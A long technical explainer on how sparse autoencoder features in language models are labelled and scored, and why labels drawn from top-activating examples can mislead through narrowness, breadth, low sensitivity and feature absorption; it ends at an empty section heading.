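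Across 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation scores was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. Fuzzing also agreed best with human ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, though this comparison covered only 81 features. A good fuzzing score is evidence that the label describes the right tokens, and a good detection score that it describes the right kind of text. Having both is better, but the "stop" example shows that a label can score well on both when tested with random texts and still be too broad.

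Scorers can also make mistakes. In July 2024 tests, EleutherAI found that they largely failed to recognise incorrect markings. There were five correctly marked texts for every two incorrect ones, so a scorer that accepted every marking would have had a plain accuracy of 71%. EleutherAI instead reported balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on correctly and incorrectly marked texts and would give that scorer 50%.

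EleutherAI also tried the test in reverse. A model wrote 10 texts from each label, and the researchers counted how many activated the feature. For a significant fraction of 300 labels, the texts failed to activate the corresponding feature. This method tests sensitivity directly and doesn't require good non-activating texts.

### Weak activations and effects on output

The simplest way to improve labels is to show the explainer weak activations as well as strong ones, since the top examples may leave out much of what a feature responds to. Paulo and colleagues found that this raised average scores. The explainer labeled one feature as being about buffers that separate or protect things when it saw only the top examples, but its label also covered "buff" and Buffy, the television character, when it saw a sample across all strengths. The fuzzing score rose from 0.80 to 0.95 and the detection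 score from 0.74 to 0.93.

Using a wider sample doesn't always help. For another feature, the top examples led to a clear label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection. The wider sample led to a muddled label about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. Weak activations can show that a label is too narrow, but they can also obscure the main pattern.

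Some features are hard to interpret from any sample of input text. In Pythia, a small open model, EleutherAI examined a feature that fired on unrelated function words and punctuation marks. The tokens it promoted most were "her", "she", "herself" and similar words, so the feature seems to make female pronouns more likely. No description of the punctuation marks would have revealed that.

In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) argue for describing features by their effect on the model's output. Their output score tests a label by steering. The model writes text with the labelled feature turned up, and then with each of two random features turned up instead. A judge model picks the set of text that best matches the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

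Paulo and colleagues developed a similar test, which measures how much more likely a scorer finds a label after reading text that the model wrote with the feature turned up. In layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features with low fuzzing scores tended to do slightly better on this test. Many features that looked uninterpretable from their inputs had effects the researchers could describe. A feature may therefore score low on the usual tests because the explainer had the wrong kind of evidence, rather than because the feature is meaningless.

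### Several labels for one feature

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives each feature several labels instead of assuming it has a single meaning. The method takes 1,000 excerpts from the top 1% of a feature's activations and sorts them into five clusters by meaning. Gemini 1.5 Pro then writes a label for each cluster from its 20 strongest excerpts. The feature probably has one meaning if the five labels are similar, and several if they differ widely. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as possibly having a single meaning received labels about quantities, articles and opinions, among others.

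To score a label, the researchers have a language model write 10 texts that fit it, then compare the feature's activations on those texts with its activations on 1,000 random texts. The score, called AUC, is the share of matching-random pairs in which the matching text has the higher activation, so 0.5 is chance.

PRISM did well on neurons and poorly on SAE features. For GPT-2 XL neurons, the best of its five labels averaged 0.85, compared with 0.64 for the older single labels. For GPT-2 small SAE features, the best label averaged 0.57, the same as labels from Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method. For Gemma Scope features, the best label averaged 0.54, compared with 0.58 for Gur-Arieh and colleagues' method. The average over all five PRISM labels for those features was 0.43, worse than chance. Taking the best of five gives PRISM an advantage over methods that produce only one label.

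The scoring formula may understate how well the labels fit SAE features. It gives no credit for ties, and an SAE feature is zero on most texts, so a label that fails to activate the feature could score well below 0.5. The results are therefore weak evidence that SAE labels are bad, but they give little reason to expect five labels to be better than one. PRISM still uses only the top 1% of activations.

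### Explainers that learn from the feature

The explainer can also test its labels. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent repeatedly proposes a label, tests it and revises it. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) uses such tests to train the explainer.

Their explainer labels a feature from its writing direction, without reading any example texts. The software adds this direction to the explainer's own residual stream at a placeholder in the prompt, scaled to match the length of the vector already there. The researchers first train the explainer to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels. It then writes six candidate labels for each of thousands of new features. A second model writes four texts for each candidate, and the researchers run these texts through the original model to measure how strongly the feature fires. They then train the explainer to prefer the candidate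 whose texts activate the feature most over a plausible one that did worse. They carry out this step twice.

In the main test, a model writes 10 new sentences from each label, and the score is the percentage that push the feature above half of its highest recorded activation. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, SAEExplainer's labels scored 46%, compared with 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's, 39% for GPT-5's, and 21% for Neuronpedia's default labels, which GPT-4o mini wrote. Across six layers in three models, the default labels scored between 16% and 38%, which suggests that many labels on current displays are poor guides to what strongly activates a feature.

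In one case, Neuronpedia labeled a feature as being about web development and programming instructions, but a sentence about HTML buttons didn't activate it. SAEExplainer's label for the same feature named the Dart programming language and some of its libraries. A sentence written from that label reached an activation of 135.5, above the previous record of 80.6.

These gains partly reflect the training objective, since the test is very similar to the training reward, although it used different prompts. The test also measures sensitivity and provides little evidence about specificity. In the earlier example, the label "'stop' after 'don't'" would pass every time, despite missing "won't". A real label in SAEExplainer, about film titles containing the word "Hates", raises the same doubt. An invented list of such titles activated the feature very strongly, but that doesn't show whether the feature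 also fires on "hates" outside film titles.

He and colleagues found signs of this narrowing themselves. When they increased the number of candidate labels per feature from 2 to 10, more of the generated sentences activated the feature, but the labels described the feature's effect on the model's output less accurately. They attribute this to a trade-off between triggering the feature as strongly as possible and capturing its full meaning.

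*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) presents a similar method, developed independently. It also inserts a feature's writing direction into a language model and trains the model to describe it, but it trains only on existing Neuronpedia labels, after another model has filtered out unreliable ones. Once trained, it can label a new dictionary for the same layer without running any text samples through the model. It can also label features from a different model in the same family after learning a simple conversion between the two models' internal spaces.

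Its accuracy is harder to judge. The researchers measured how often its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's, counting only features whose labels had passed the filter. The best version, for layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B, agreed on 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set. The version for layer 22 of the 1B model agreed on 11% or less. As Meng and colleagues note, agreement doesn't show that either label is correct, and a model trained on Neuronpedia's labels may also learn their mistakes.

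For a feature that always fired most strongly on the word "forever", Neuronpedia's label described lasting and eternal states, while SAEVerbalizer's was "forever". For another feature, which fires on words such as "guarana", "gucci" and "guillaume", both methods identified the initial "gu". The usual pipeline can therefore find a word fragment like "const", but it doesn't do so reliably.

### Which part of the pipeline fails?

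A label may be bad because the explainer failed or because the feature has no clear pattern to describe. In *DECODE* (November 2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They examined all 16,384 features in a dictionary for layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Each feature had 20 activating examples of varying strength and three labels, one each from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Each label had a fuzzing score, a detection score and a score for how close its meaning was to that of the activating texts.

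Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours sorting the features in stages. They began by checking pairs of features with similar writing directions for any that split one concept arbitrarily. One expert found a feature that fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but apparently not on "state", which activated a separate feature. Each feature's label looked fine on its own, and the expert noticed the problem only by comparing the two.

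For the remaining features, the experts judged whether each label matched the activating examples. If a label didn't match, they decided whether the explainers had missed a pattern in the wording, missed a pattern in the context, or had no coherent pattern to find. The experts couldn't inspect all 16,384 features in two hours, so a classifier trained on each expert's decisions sorted the rest. The table shows the final number of features in each category, with the number sorted by hand in brackets.

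| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 (41) | 7,567 (40) | 7,319 (61) |
| No coherent pattern | 7,123 (16) | 7,369 (20) | 7,613 (25) |
| Explainers missed wording | 70 (3) | 1,187 (6) | 820 (4) |
| Explainers missed context | 731 (2) | 243 (3) | 590 (2) |
| Concept split arbitrarily | 57 (26) | 18 (16) | 42 (14) |

By this count, 45% to 51% of the features had good labels. Another 43% to 46% had no coherent pattern, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the SAE. Only 5% to 9% had bad labels because of the explainers. If that is right, better explainers would fix only a small share of the bad labels on this dictionary.

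The percentages are much less certain than they look, because the experts sorted fewer than 1% of the features by hand. To check the results, one of the researchers, with help from Claude Opus 4.8, reviewed the 233 features that at least one expert had sorted. The experts' decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65 on macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. The classifiers scored 0.23 to 0.29. These features were harder than average for the classifiers, so their score across the whole dictionary may be higher.

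The gap is also smaller among the hand-sorted features, where only 18% to 24% had no coherent pattern, about half the share after automatic sorting. These features aren't a random sample either, since the software chose which ones to show the experts. All three experts still found more incoherent features than missed wordings, and several times as many incoherent features as missed contexts, so the ranking is better supported than the percentages.

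In DECODE, Kim and colleagues also tested whether scores can replace human judgement by sorting the same features with fixed score thresholds and no experts. Of the features without a coherent pattern, this method recognised only 10% and classed 58% as well explained. Each expert, together with the classifier, recognised between 67% and 87%. A display that hid low-scoring labels would therefore still show many labels for features that seem to have no clear meaning.

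One expert said that patterns in wording were easier to overlook than patterns in meaning, so the category for missed wording, where a feature like "const" would belong, may be too small. The category for incoherent features may also be too large, because the experts judged features by the texts that activate them, and a feature with a clear effect on the output could look like noise. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such features may need their own category. Paulo and colleagues found many of them just one layer later in the same model, although in a larger dictionary. Kim and colleagues propose retraining the SAE to fix incoherent features, but that would be the wrong fix for these, which need a label describing what they make the model write.

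## Why can a few top activating examples mislead about what a feature detects?

People and many explainers usually judge a feature by the passages on which it fires most strongly. These are a small and unusual sample of the passages on which it fires. For one of the Llama Scope dictionaries, Neuronpedia draws its examples from 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. A feature with an activation density of 0.1% fires on about 3,100 of those tokens. If its page shows 20 examples with one firing in each, the reader sees about 0.6% of the firings, all among the strongest.

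A density of 0.1% is low for some dictionaries and high for others. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for writing texts that activate a chosen feature, sets the low-density limit at 0.1% for Gemma Scope but counts anything above 0.061% as high for Llama Scope. The table shows how much of a feature's activity 20 examples would cover in Neuronpedia's sample.

| Activation density | Firings in 3.1 million tokens | Share covered by 20 examples |
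|---|---|---|
| 0.006% | 189 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 3,146 | 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 15,729 | 0.13% |
| 2% | 62,915 | 0.03% |

The top row matches a real Llama Scope feature that Neuronpedia labels as being about website features and user engagement. The shares would be higher if the feature fired several times in each passage, but the passages would still be extreme cases.

Picking the examples by activation strength is a bigger problem than showing only a few. If one use of a feature accounts for 10% of its firings, 20 random firings have an 88% chance of including it, but the top 20 may leave out even the most common use. Suppose a feature fires 300 times on one kind of text, always at a strength above 8, and 2,800 times on another kind, always below 8. All of the top 20 examples, and even the top 200, would come from the first kind, although the second accounts for 90% of the firings.

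### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

A label is too narrow if the feature also fires on things missing from its listed examples. *From Input to Output* (2026) looks for such gaps by putting tokens from the model's vocabulary into short, fixed templates and measuring how the feature responds. One feature had 45 examples on Neuronpedia, and in most of them it fired on the English word "the". The templates revealed 22 tokens that activated the feature but appeared in none of the 45 examples. Together with related forms in Italian, French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew, these tokens suggested that the feature responds to expressions of location in many languages. An explainer given only the 45 examples would have been very unlikely to identify this pattern.

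The templates also turned up "endforeach", a keyword in the programming language PHP. It ranked first in five of six templates and second in the other, but again no Neuronpedia example contained it. Such tokens may well occur in Neuronpedia's text sample without ranking high enough to be listed. Short templates have a weakness too, since a feature that needs a paragraph of context may not respond to them.

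Labels can also be too broad. *Exploring Decomposability of SAE Features* reports a test on randomly chosen Gemma Scope features from layer 20 of the 2B model. ChatGPT divided what each feature was supposed to detect into five parts and wrote three sentences for each part. A feature for Einstein, for example, might have parts for physics, relativity and fame. About 35% of the features fired across all five parts, while others fired on only some. Neuronpedia's description of one feature was historical and political context in Denmark, but the feature responded mostly to war, especially the German occupation during the Second World War.

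About a third of the features didn't fire on any of the sentences. Some of the failures were due to bad labels, but in others ChatGPT described a pattern, such as curly braces, without typing the characters that would have activated the feature.

The error in the Denmark label is hard to see from the examples, because a passage about the occupation is also about Danish history and politics. But the label would lead a reader to expect the feature to fire on a passage about Danish elections too. To find the error, someone has to test the feature on texts that fit the label but aren't among the examples.

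### The "cats" feature and cataracts

Sometimes a label names a topic when the feature responds to a string of letters. This probably happened with the "const" feature that one explainer labelled "Constellation". The 2026 web page KnowUrLLM, titled *When an LLM reads a sentence, what is really in its “brain”?*, has another likely case. It maps 6,000 GPT-2 features from Neuronpedia as dots coloured by topic, and one labelled "cats" fires in a sentence about patients after a cataracts procedure.

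KnowUrLLM gives two conflicting explanations for this. The main one, illustrated with a cartoon, is that the model is thinking about cats while it reads about eye surgery. The text suggests that such mismatches can cause hallucination, where a model confidently states something false. Further down, the page gives a simpler explanation, that the feature fires on the letters c-a-t and its label is wrong.

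The simpler explanation is more likely because it requires only a mistake by the explainer, and such mistakes are common. If the top examples all contained the word "cat", an explainer would naturally write "cats", whether the feature detected the animal or the letters. A wrong label can mislead people who read the map, but it can't make GPT-2 hallucinate, because the label is not part of GPT-2.

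A third possibility is that the label is right and the model hasn't misunderstood anything. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activation vector at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the software splits "cataracts" after "cat", as KnowUrLLM's account implies, the vector at "cat" can't reflect the rest of the word. The text so far is "patients after a cat", which could continue with "bite", so a feature that does detect cats might fire there and stop at the next token.

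A few more texts would help to separate these explanations:

| Text | If the feature detects the animal | If it detects the letters |
|---|---|---|
| "The cat slept" | fires | fires |
| "The kitten slept" | fires on "kitten" | stays unlit |
| "catapult", split after "cat" | may fire on "cat" | fires on "cat" |

The single sentence about cataracts leaves open whether the feature detects the animal or the letters "cat". Testing "The cat slept" wouldn't settle this, because it contains both. "Kitten" is a better test because it refers to the animal without those letters. The output tokens that the feature promotes would also help, as they did for "const". KnowUrLLM's project notes acknowledge that linking the mismatch too strongly to hallucination would overgeneralise from one sample.

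### When a different text sample gives a different label

Researchers knew that top examples could mislead before anyone used SAEs on language models at scale. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an earlier Google language model that represents a sentence as 768 numbers at its final layer. They treated each number as a neuron and searched 624,712 sentences for those that scored highest on it. The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random part of Wikipedia, and online novels.

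Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear but different meaning in each of three text collections. On Quora, the sentences that activated it most were questions about what particular songs mean. In the Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. A researcher with only one of these collections would have had good reason to be confident in the wrong label.

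To find out how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of 10 sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. The table shows how often both annotators found a pattern.

| What the 10 sentences were | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

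Directions chosen at random produced clear patterns in their top examples as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern was poor evidence that a neuron had a meaning of its own. The patterns also changed with the collection the examples came from, and each neuron showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to several causes. Each collection occupies its own region of the model's internal space, distinct enough that a simple classifier could tell the collections apart, so each supplies different candidates for the top 10. Similar sentences also lie close together, so if one scores highly in some direction, its neighbours probably will too, and the top 10 can share a theme that has little to do with the direction. Finally, people may see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per set and another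 1.6.

Unusual sentences made the illusion worse. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of all top-10 places, but the illusion persisted when the researchers removed them.

BERT did have some directions with a stable meaning, but far fewer than any one collection would suggest. The researchers checked whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce.

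SAE features should be less prone to this illusion because they are zero on most text. A BERT neuron has a value for every sentence, so every collection has a top 10 even if nothing in it is relevant. An SAE feature for HTML tags would probably not fire at all in a collection of novels, so there would be no top examples to misread. But a narrow collection could still show only one use of a feature that has several.

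No one seems to have directly repeated the BERT study with SAE features. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) comes closest. It uses text from four datasets and labels features of two open models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, from the 10 sentences that activate each feature most. Its main finding is that choices in the labelling pipeline account for most of the variation in label scores. This is a reason to distrust comparisons between scores from different pipelines, but it doesn't show how often a new dataset would change a feature's apparent meaning.

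Paulo and colleagues found that label scores changed little when they collected examples from text other than the SAE's training data. This is mildly reassuring, but two labels can score equally well and mean different things. For example, each of the three descriptions of neuron 221 would probably have scored well on the collection it came from.

### How well labels fit weaker firings

To measure specificity, researchers need some way of deciding whether the labelled concept is present that doesn't depend on the feature. For their Arabic script feature, Bricken and colleagues gave each piece of text s a score:

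log [P(s | Arabic script) / P(s)]

The score is high if the text is much more likely in Arabic script than in the dataset as a whole. They then sorted the firings by strength and checked how many fell on Arabic. Overall, 81% did, but only 25% of the weakest firings did.

Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in the dataset but 25% of the tokens on which this feature is barely active, about 190 times what chance would predict. Weak activation is therefore some evidence of Arabic, but not enough to assume that it is present.

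Most concepts are harder to test for than an alphabet, so one of the researchers ran a wider check, rating how well examples fitted a proposed meaning without knowing whether they came from a feature or a neuron. The examples came from 11 evenly spaced bands between zero and the highest activation. The researchers sampled this way because they thought their earlier work had relied too much on top examples, which can make a neuron with several meanings look as if it had one. Across 412 bands from 162 features and neurons, examples from the stronger bands fitted better.

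*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) compares a feature for apostrophes with the residual stream entry that best represents them. The feature fired mostly on apostrophes, especially when it fired strongly. The residual stream entry carried different information at different strengths, so its top examples would have shown only part of its range.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found a method that also works for less clear-cut concepts. They asked Claude 3 Opus to rate how well a label matched the text at each firing, on four levels:

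- 3: the label clearly fits the text on which the feature fires.
- 2: it fits that text loosely, or fits the words nearby.
- 1: it has only a vague connection, or one to a more distant part of the passage.
- 0: it is irrelevant to the whole passage.

Claude rated about 1,000 firings for each of four features, which the researchers had picked because their meanings seemed simple. Strong firings all fitted their labels well, but the fit declined as activation fell. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge fired weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions. A feature for transit infrastructure, such as tunnels and ferries, fired weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular mechanical parts.

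Templeton and colleagues list several possible reasons for the decline without choosing between them. The model may use weak activations to represent low confidence or a related idea, in which case they are meaningful. Weak activations may also come from interference between overlapping directions, or from the SAE having learned a slightly wrong direction. Or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at low activation strengths.

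Sometimes the error is in the test rather than the feature. Bricken and colleagues checked a feature for DNA sequences against a rule that accepted only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G. In nearly all the disagreements they showed, the rule was wrong, for example because it rejected sequences with spaces in them. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found similar cases for a feature that predicts the word "board" when earlier text suggests a repetition. It also cites the size of the dictionary as a reason. That SAE had about 16,000 features for a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, so concepts without their own feature may show up as weak firings of several others.

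The examples used to write a label affect how well it covers the feature's activation range. Paulo and colleagues tested labels for more than 500 features on 10 examples from each tenth of that range. Labels written from top examples were better at rejecting texts on which the feature doesn't fire, but they missed more of the weaker firings. Testing only on top examples would have hidden this problem, because the labels would have been checked on the same kind of text they were written from.

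### Do strong firings matter most?

Templeton and colleagues are not very worried about the weak firings, because the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour. A firing at strength 10 adds 10 times as much to the reconstructed vector as one at strength 1. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a feature's effect on the output scores is nearly proportional to its activation, so the argument is strong there. For larger models, they write that it rests on conjectures and heuristic arguments.

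Weak firings can still matter because there are so many of them. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post by a researcher who had also trained SAEs, reexamines the ratings for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. It estimates from the graph that the median firing was rated "irrelevant" and that fewer than 10% of firings fitted the name. The post compares the name to calling water "the drowning liquid". These estimates were made by eye and cover only one feature, but they use Anthropic's own measure.

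Both sides can be right, depending on how they count. Suppose a feature fires 100 times on the bridge at strength 10 and 900 times on other things at strength 1.

| How the firings count | Share on the bridge |
|---|---|
| All equally | 10% |
| In proportion to activation | 53% |
| In proportion to squared activation | 92% |

Bricken and colleagues weighted each of the Arabic feature's firings by its activation and found that most of the total came from Arabic text. Weighting by squared activation roughly measures how much worse the SAE's reconstruction would become without those firings, because training penalises the squared length of the error.

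The equal count matters most to someone reading a feature map. If they know only that the bridge feature is active, the name has a 10% chance of being right in this example. If they also know that the activation is 10, the name is certainly right. A raw activation helps little unless the reader knows the feature's usual range, which is a good reason to display activation as a share of the feature's peak.

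Even a page that shows examples from every activation strength can mislead about how common each strength is. Anthropic's feature pages sample from evenly spaced bands of activation strength, so a band with very few firings can take up as much space as one with most of them. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* proposes printing the share of firings in each band.

Another solution would be to hide weak activations. Templeton and colleagues report that setting them to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. One commenter on the post agrees that removing weak activations harms the model's predictions less than removing strong ones, but points out that it still does some harm. The model may use weak activations in other computations, and several weakly active features together might represent something none of them represents alone.

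It is also hard to choose a cutoff when a decision depends on it. The post describes a hypothetical safety system that shuts down a model when a feature for code errors fires too much. A low cutoff would cause many false alarms, while a high one would miss some real errors. Knowing how strongly the top examples activate the feature gives little help in finding a cutoff between the two.

### Looking for counterexamples

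A better way to check a label is to write texts on which it would fail if it were wrong. Templeton and colleagues did this by hand for the code error feature. It fired on a Python program with the variable name "right" misspelled as "rihgt", so at first it could have been a feature for errors in Python, for misspellings in general or for misspellings in code. The researchers tried several texts:

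- It fired on the same misspelling in two other programming languages, so it wasn't specific to Python.
- It stayed unlit when "rihgt" appeared in ordinary English, so it wasn't a general detector of misspellings.
- It fired on a division by zero, so it covered more than misspellings.

They concluded that the feature represents a broad range of errors in code, but noted that they hadn't shown it covers all of them. Each text was useful because two possible labels would lead to different predictions about it.

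Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, automate part of this search. They argue that existing labels tend to be too broad and tend not to account for features with more than one meaning. Their method looks for close negatives, sentences that resemble the ones that activate a feature but don't activate it. For the Denmark feature, one might be a sentence about a Danish election. The label would wrongly predict that the feature fires there, just as the label "stop" did for "bus stop".

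They also divide labels into separate components and refine them repeatedly with a tree-based search. Both changes improved the labels, and the close negatives exposed biases in earlier labelling methods. Close negatives reveal labels that cover too much, but to find one that covers too little, researchers need examples of the feature firing outside the label, including examples where it fires weakly.

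Counterexamples are especially important for labels that imply a model has an ability. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested supposed reasoning features. They started with features that fire more on text containing step-by-step reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few tokens into passages to test whether those tokens alone would activate the features. They also used a language model to search for counterexamples, including variants of the top-activating reasoning passages on which the feature no longer fired. None of the features met their criteria for genuine reasoning.

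They suggest that the pressure to use few features may be partly responsible. In a simplified mathematical model, this pressure can favour a stable cue that accompanies reasoning over the reasoning itself, which varies much more between passages. For example, a feature that fired on "therefore" could have top examples full of careful arguments, and an explainer could reasonably label it "logical reasoning".

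## If a feature stays unlit, is the concept absent?

If a user enters a harmful request and the point labelled "harmful requests" stays dark, the model may not have represented the request as harmful. But the point would also stay dark if the feature didn't activate on this particular wording, if a narrower feature activated instead, or if the display left out the activation. If the dictionary has no feature for harmful requests, the map won't have a point for them.

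### How often features miss

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested how reliably features fire on text that closely resembles their activating examples. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages on which it fires, 10 of them from among its strongest activations. GPT-4.1 mini then wrote 10 new texts like these passages. It worked from the passages rather than a label for the feature, because a bad label could make a reliable feature look unreliable. The feature's sensitivity was the share of the new texts on which it fired.

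In a dictionary of about 1 million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the tested features had labels that scored at least 0.9 in an automated test. Most of these features fired on more than half of the new texts, but 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer. A feature with a high-scoring label can therefore still be unreliable.

To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, human raters compared 102 texts with the features' real examples without knowing where each text came from. They judged 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed to activate their feature to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the texts that did activate it. The sample is small and one of the researchers helped with the rating, but the two figures are close enough to suggest that the failures were usually due to the features rather than the texts.

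Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features, but only between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with 1 million. The researchers dropped features that fired too rarely or stopped firing on shortened passages, so these averages exclude 51% of the features in the 65,000-feature dictionaries and 79% in the 1-million-feature ones. Sensitivity also fell with size among smaller dictionaries of seven different designs.

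How much an unlit point should change a reader's mind depends on its sensitivity, s, and on how likely the concept was to be there in the first place, p. If the feature never fires without the concept, the chance that the concept is present although the point is unlit is:

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

| Sensitivity | Concept 1% likely beforehand | 50% likely | 90% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 0.07% | 7% | 39% |
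| 0.86 | 0.14% | 12% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 33% | 82% |
| 0.2 | 0.8% | 44% | 88% |

The right-hand column describes the usual situation when someone deliberately types a sentence about the concept. An unlit point is then more likely to be a miss than a real absence, unless the feature is very sensitive. It is even weaker evidence of absence when the label poorly describes what activates the feature, and most users have only the label to go by.

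A TopK dictionary keeps only the most active features, so sometimes a feature stays unlit because others narrowly outrank it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK dictionaries on GPT-2 and checked whether features that fired on a text also fired on a paraphrase of it. Features only just above the cutoff failed to fire on the paraphrase 94% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. A small change in wording can push a competing feature past one near the cutoff, even if the evidence for the concept has barely changed. Rewording the prompt a few times is therefore an easy check on an unlit feature.

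Huang and colleagues attribute low sensitivity more to k, the number of features allowed to fire, than to dictionary size. When they raised k from 32 to 128, the average sensitivity of their rarer features fell from 0.65 to 0.50, but quadrupling the dictionary's size made almost no difference. Tian and colleagues instead found lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries and higher sensitivity when more features were active. The studies used different texts and very different dictionary sizes, and it is hard to say which difference explains the conflicting results. The "rare" features in the GPT-2 study also fired on 0.5% to 5% of the vectors tested, which would be fairly often in many dictionaries.

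The encoder can also compute the wrong activations when the dictionary has the right features. It computes them all in one pass, without checking whether another combination would fit the vector better. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, tested this on artificial data with known features. A small ReLU dictionary had learned almost all the right directions, and its activations had a correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. Searching for the best activations separately for each vector, with the same dictionary, raised the correlation to 0.98.

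### When a narrower feature takes over

Some misses are cases of absorption, in which a general feature stops firing where a more specific feature applies. The standard example, from *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024), is a feature in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that fires on most words beginning with S, but not on "short". The model can still spell "short", and a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the activation vectors) detects the initial S.

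A feature for the word "short" fires instead and carries the missing information. Its writing direction overlaps with the probe's "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the general feature's does, but the feature fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Setting this feature to zero had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. The effect was no longer significant after the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction.

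Training favours this arrangement because it uses fewer features. Let p be the direction for "starts with S" and q the direction for everything else about "short", where p and q are perpendicular and have length 1. The vector for "short" is then p + q. Two separate features can rebuild it with an activation of 1 each, for an L1 penalty of 2. A single feature in the direction of p + q can rebuild it equally well with an activation of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The general "starts with S" feature then has to stay off, or the reconstruction would contain p twice.

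Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they fired independently. But when one feature fired only alongside a second, more general one, the SAE's latent for the general feature stayed off whenever the specific feature was active.

They then found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features. Their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts only cases where the general feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates.

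Absorption is hard to notice from a few examples. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, describes a "starts with S" feature that might fire on 95% of the relevant tokens and miss an arbitrary 5%. Someone who tried 20 random words beginning with S would see no failure about 36% of the time. Similarly, a general deception feature could fail to fire on a type of deception that has its own feature.

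The pressure can also work in the other direction. *HiPACE* (2026) uses "absorption" for cases in which a general feature replaces the specific ones, such as a "fruit" feature that fires in place of "apple" and "pear". Suppose k specific concepts are present and each adds a detail of size α to what they share. Using only the general feature loses kα² in reconstruction but pays the sparsity penalty λ once, while using the specific features pays it k times. The general feature is cheaper when:

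λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With two concepts and α = 0.5, this happens once λ exceeds 0.5. The point for "apple" would then stay dark on a sentence about apples and pears.

Larger dictionaries may eventually reverse absorption. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. For one model, they looked for a feature that fires on anything beginning with "a". The table shows how often the best candidate fired, by the first two letters.

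| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The proposed explanation is that a dictionary has a limited number of features for each family of concepts. With only one for pets, it learns a general "pet" feature. With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no single feature fires on all pets. With three, it learns "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. The dip in the middle row disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features per text as the largest one, so the limit on active features was probably the main cause.

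The evidence from language models is less encouraging. Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity would not be enough to prevent absorption, though they tested public dictionaries of only 16,000 and 65,000 features. Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity at 1 million features, so there is no sign of a recovery there either. Those dictionaries had an L0 of 20 to 200, however, which may be too low for their size, so Peng and colleagues' theory has yet to be properly tested on a language model.

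### Split and missing concepts

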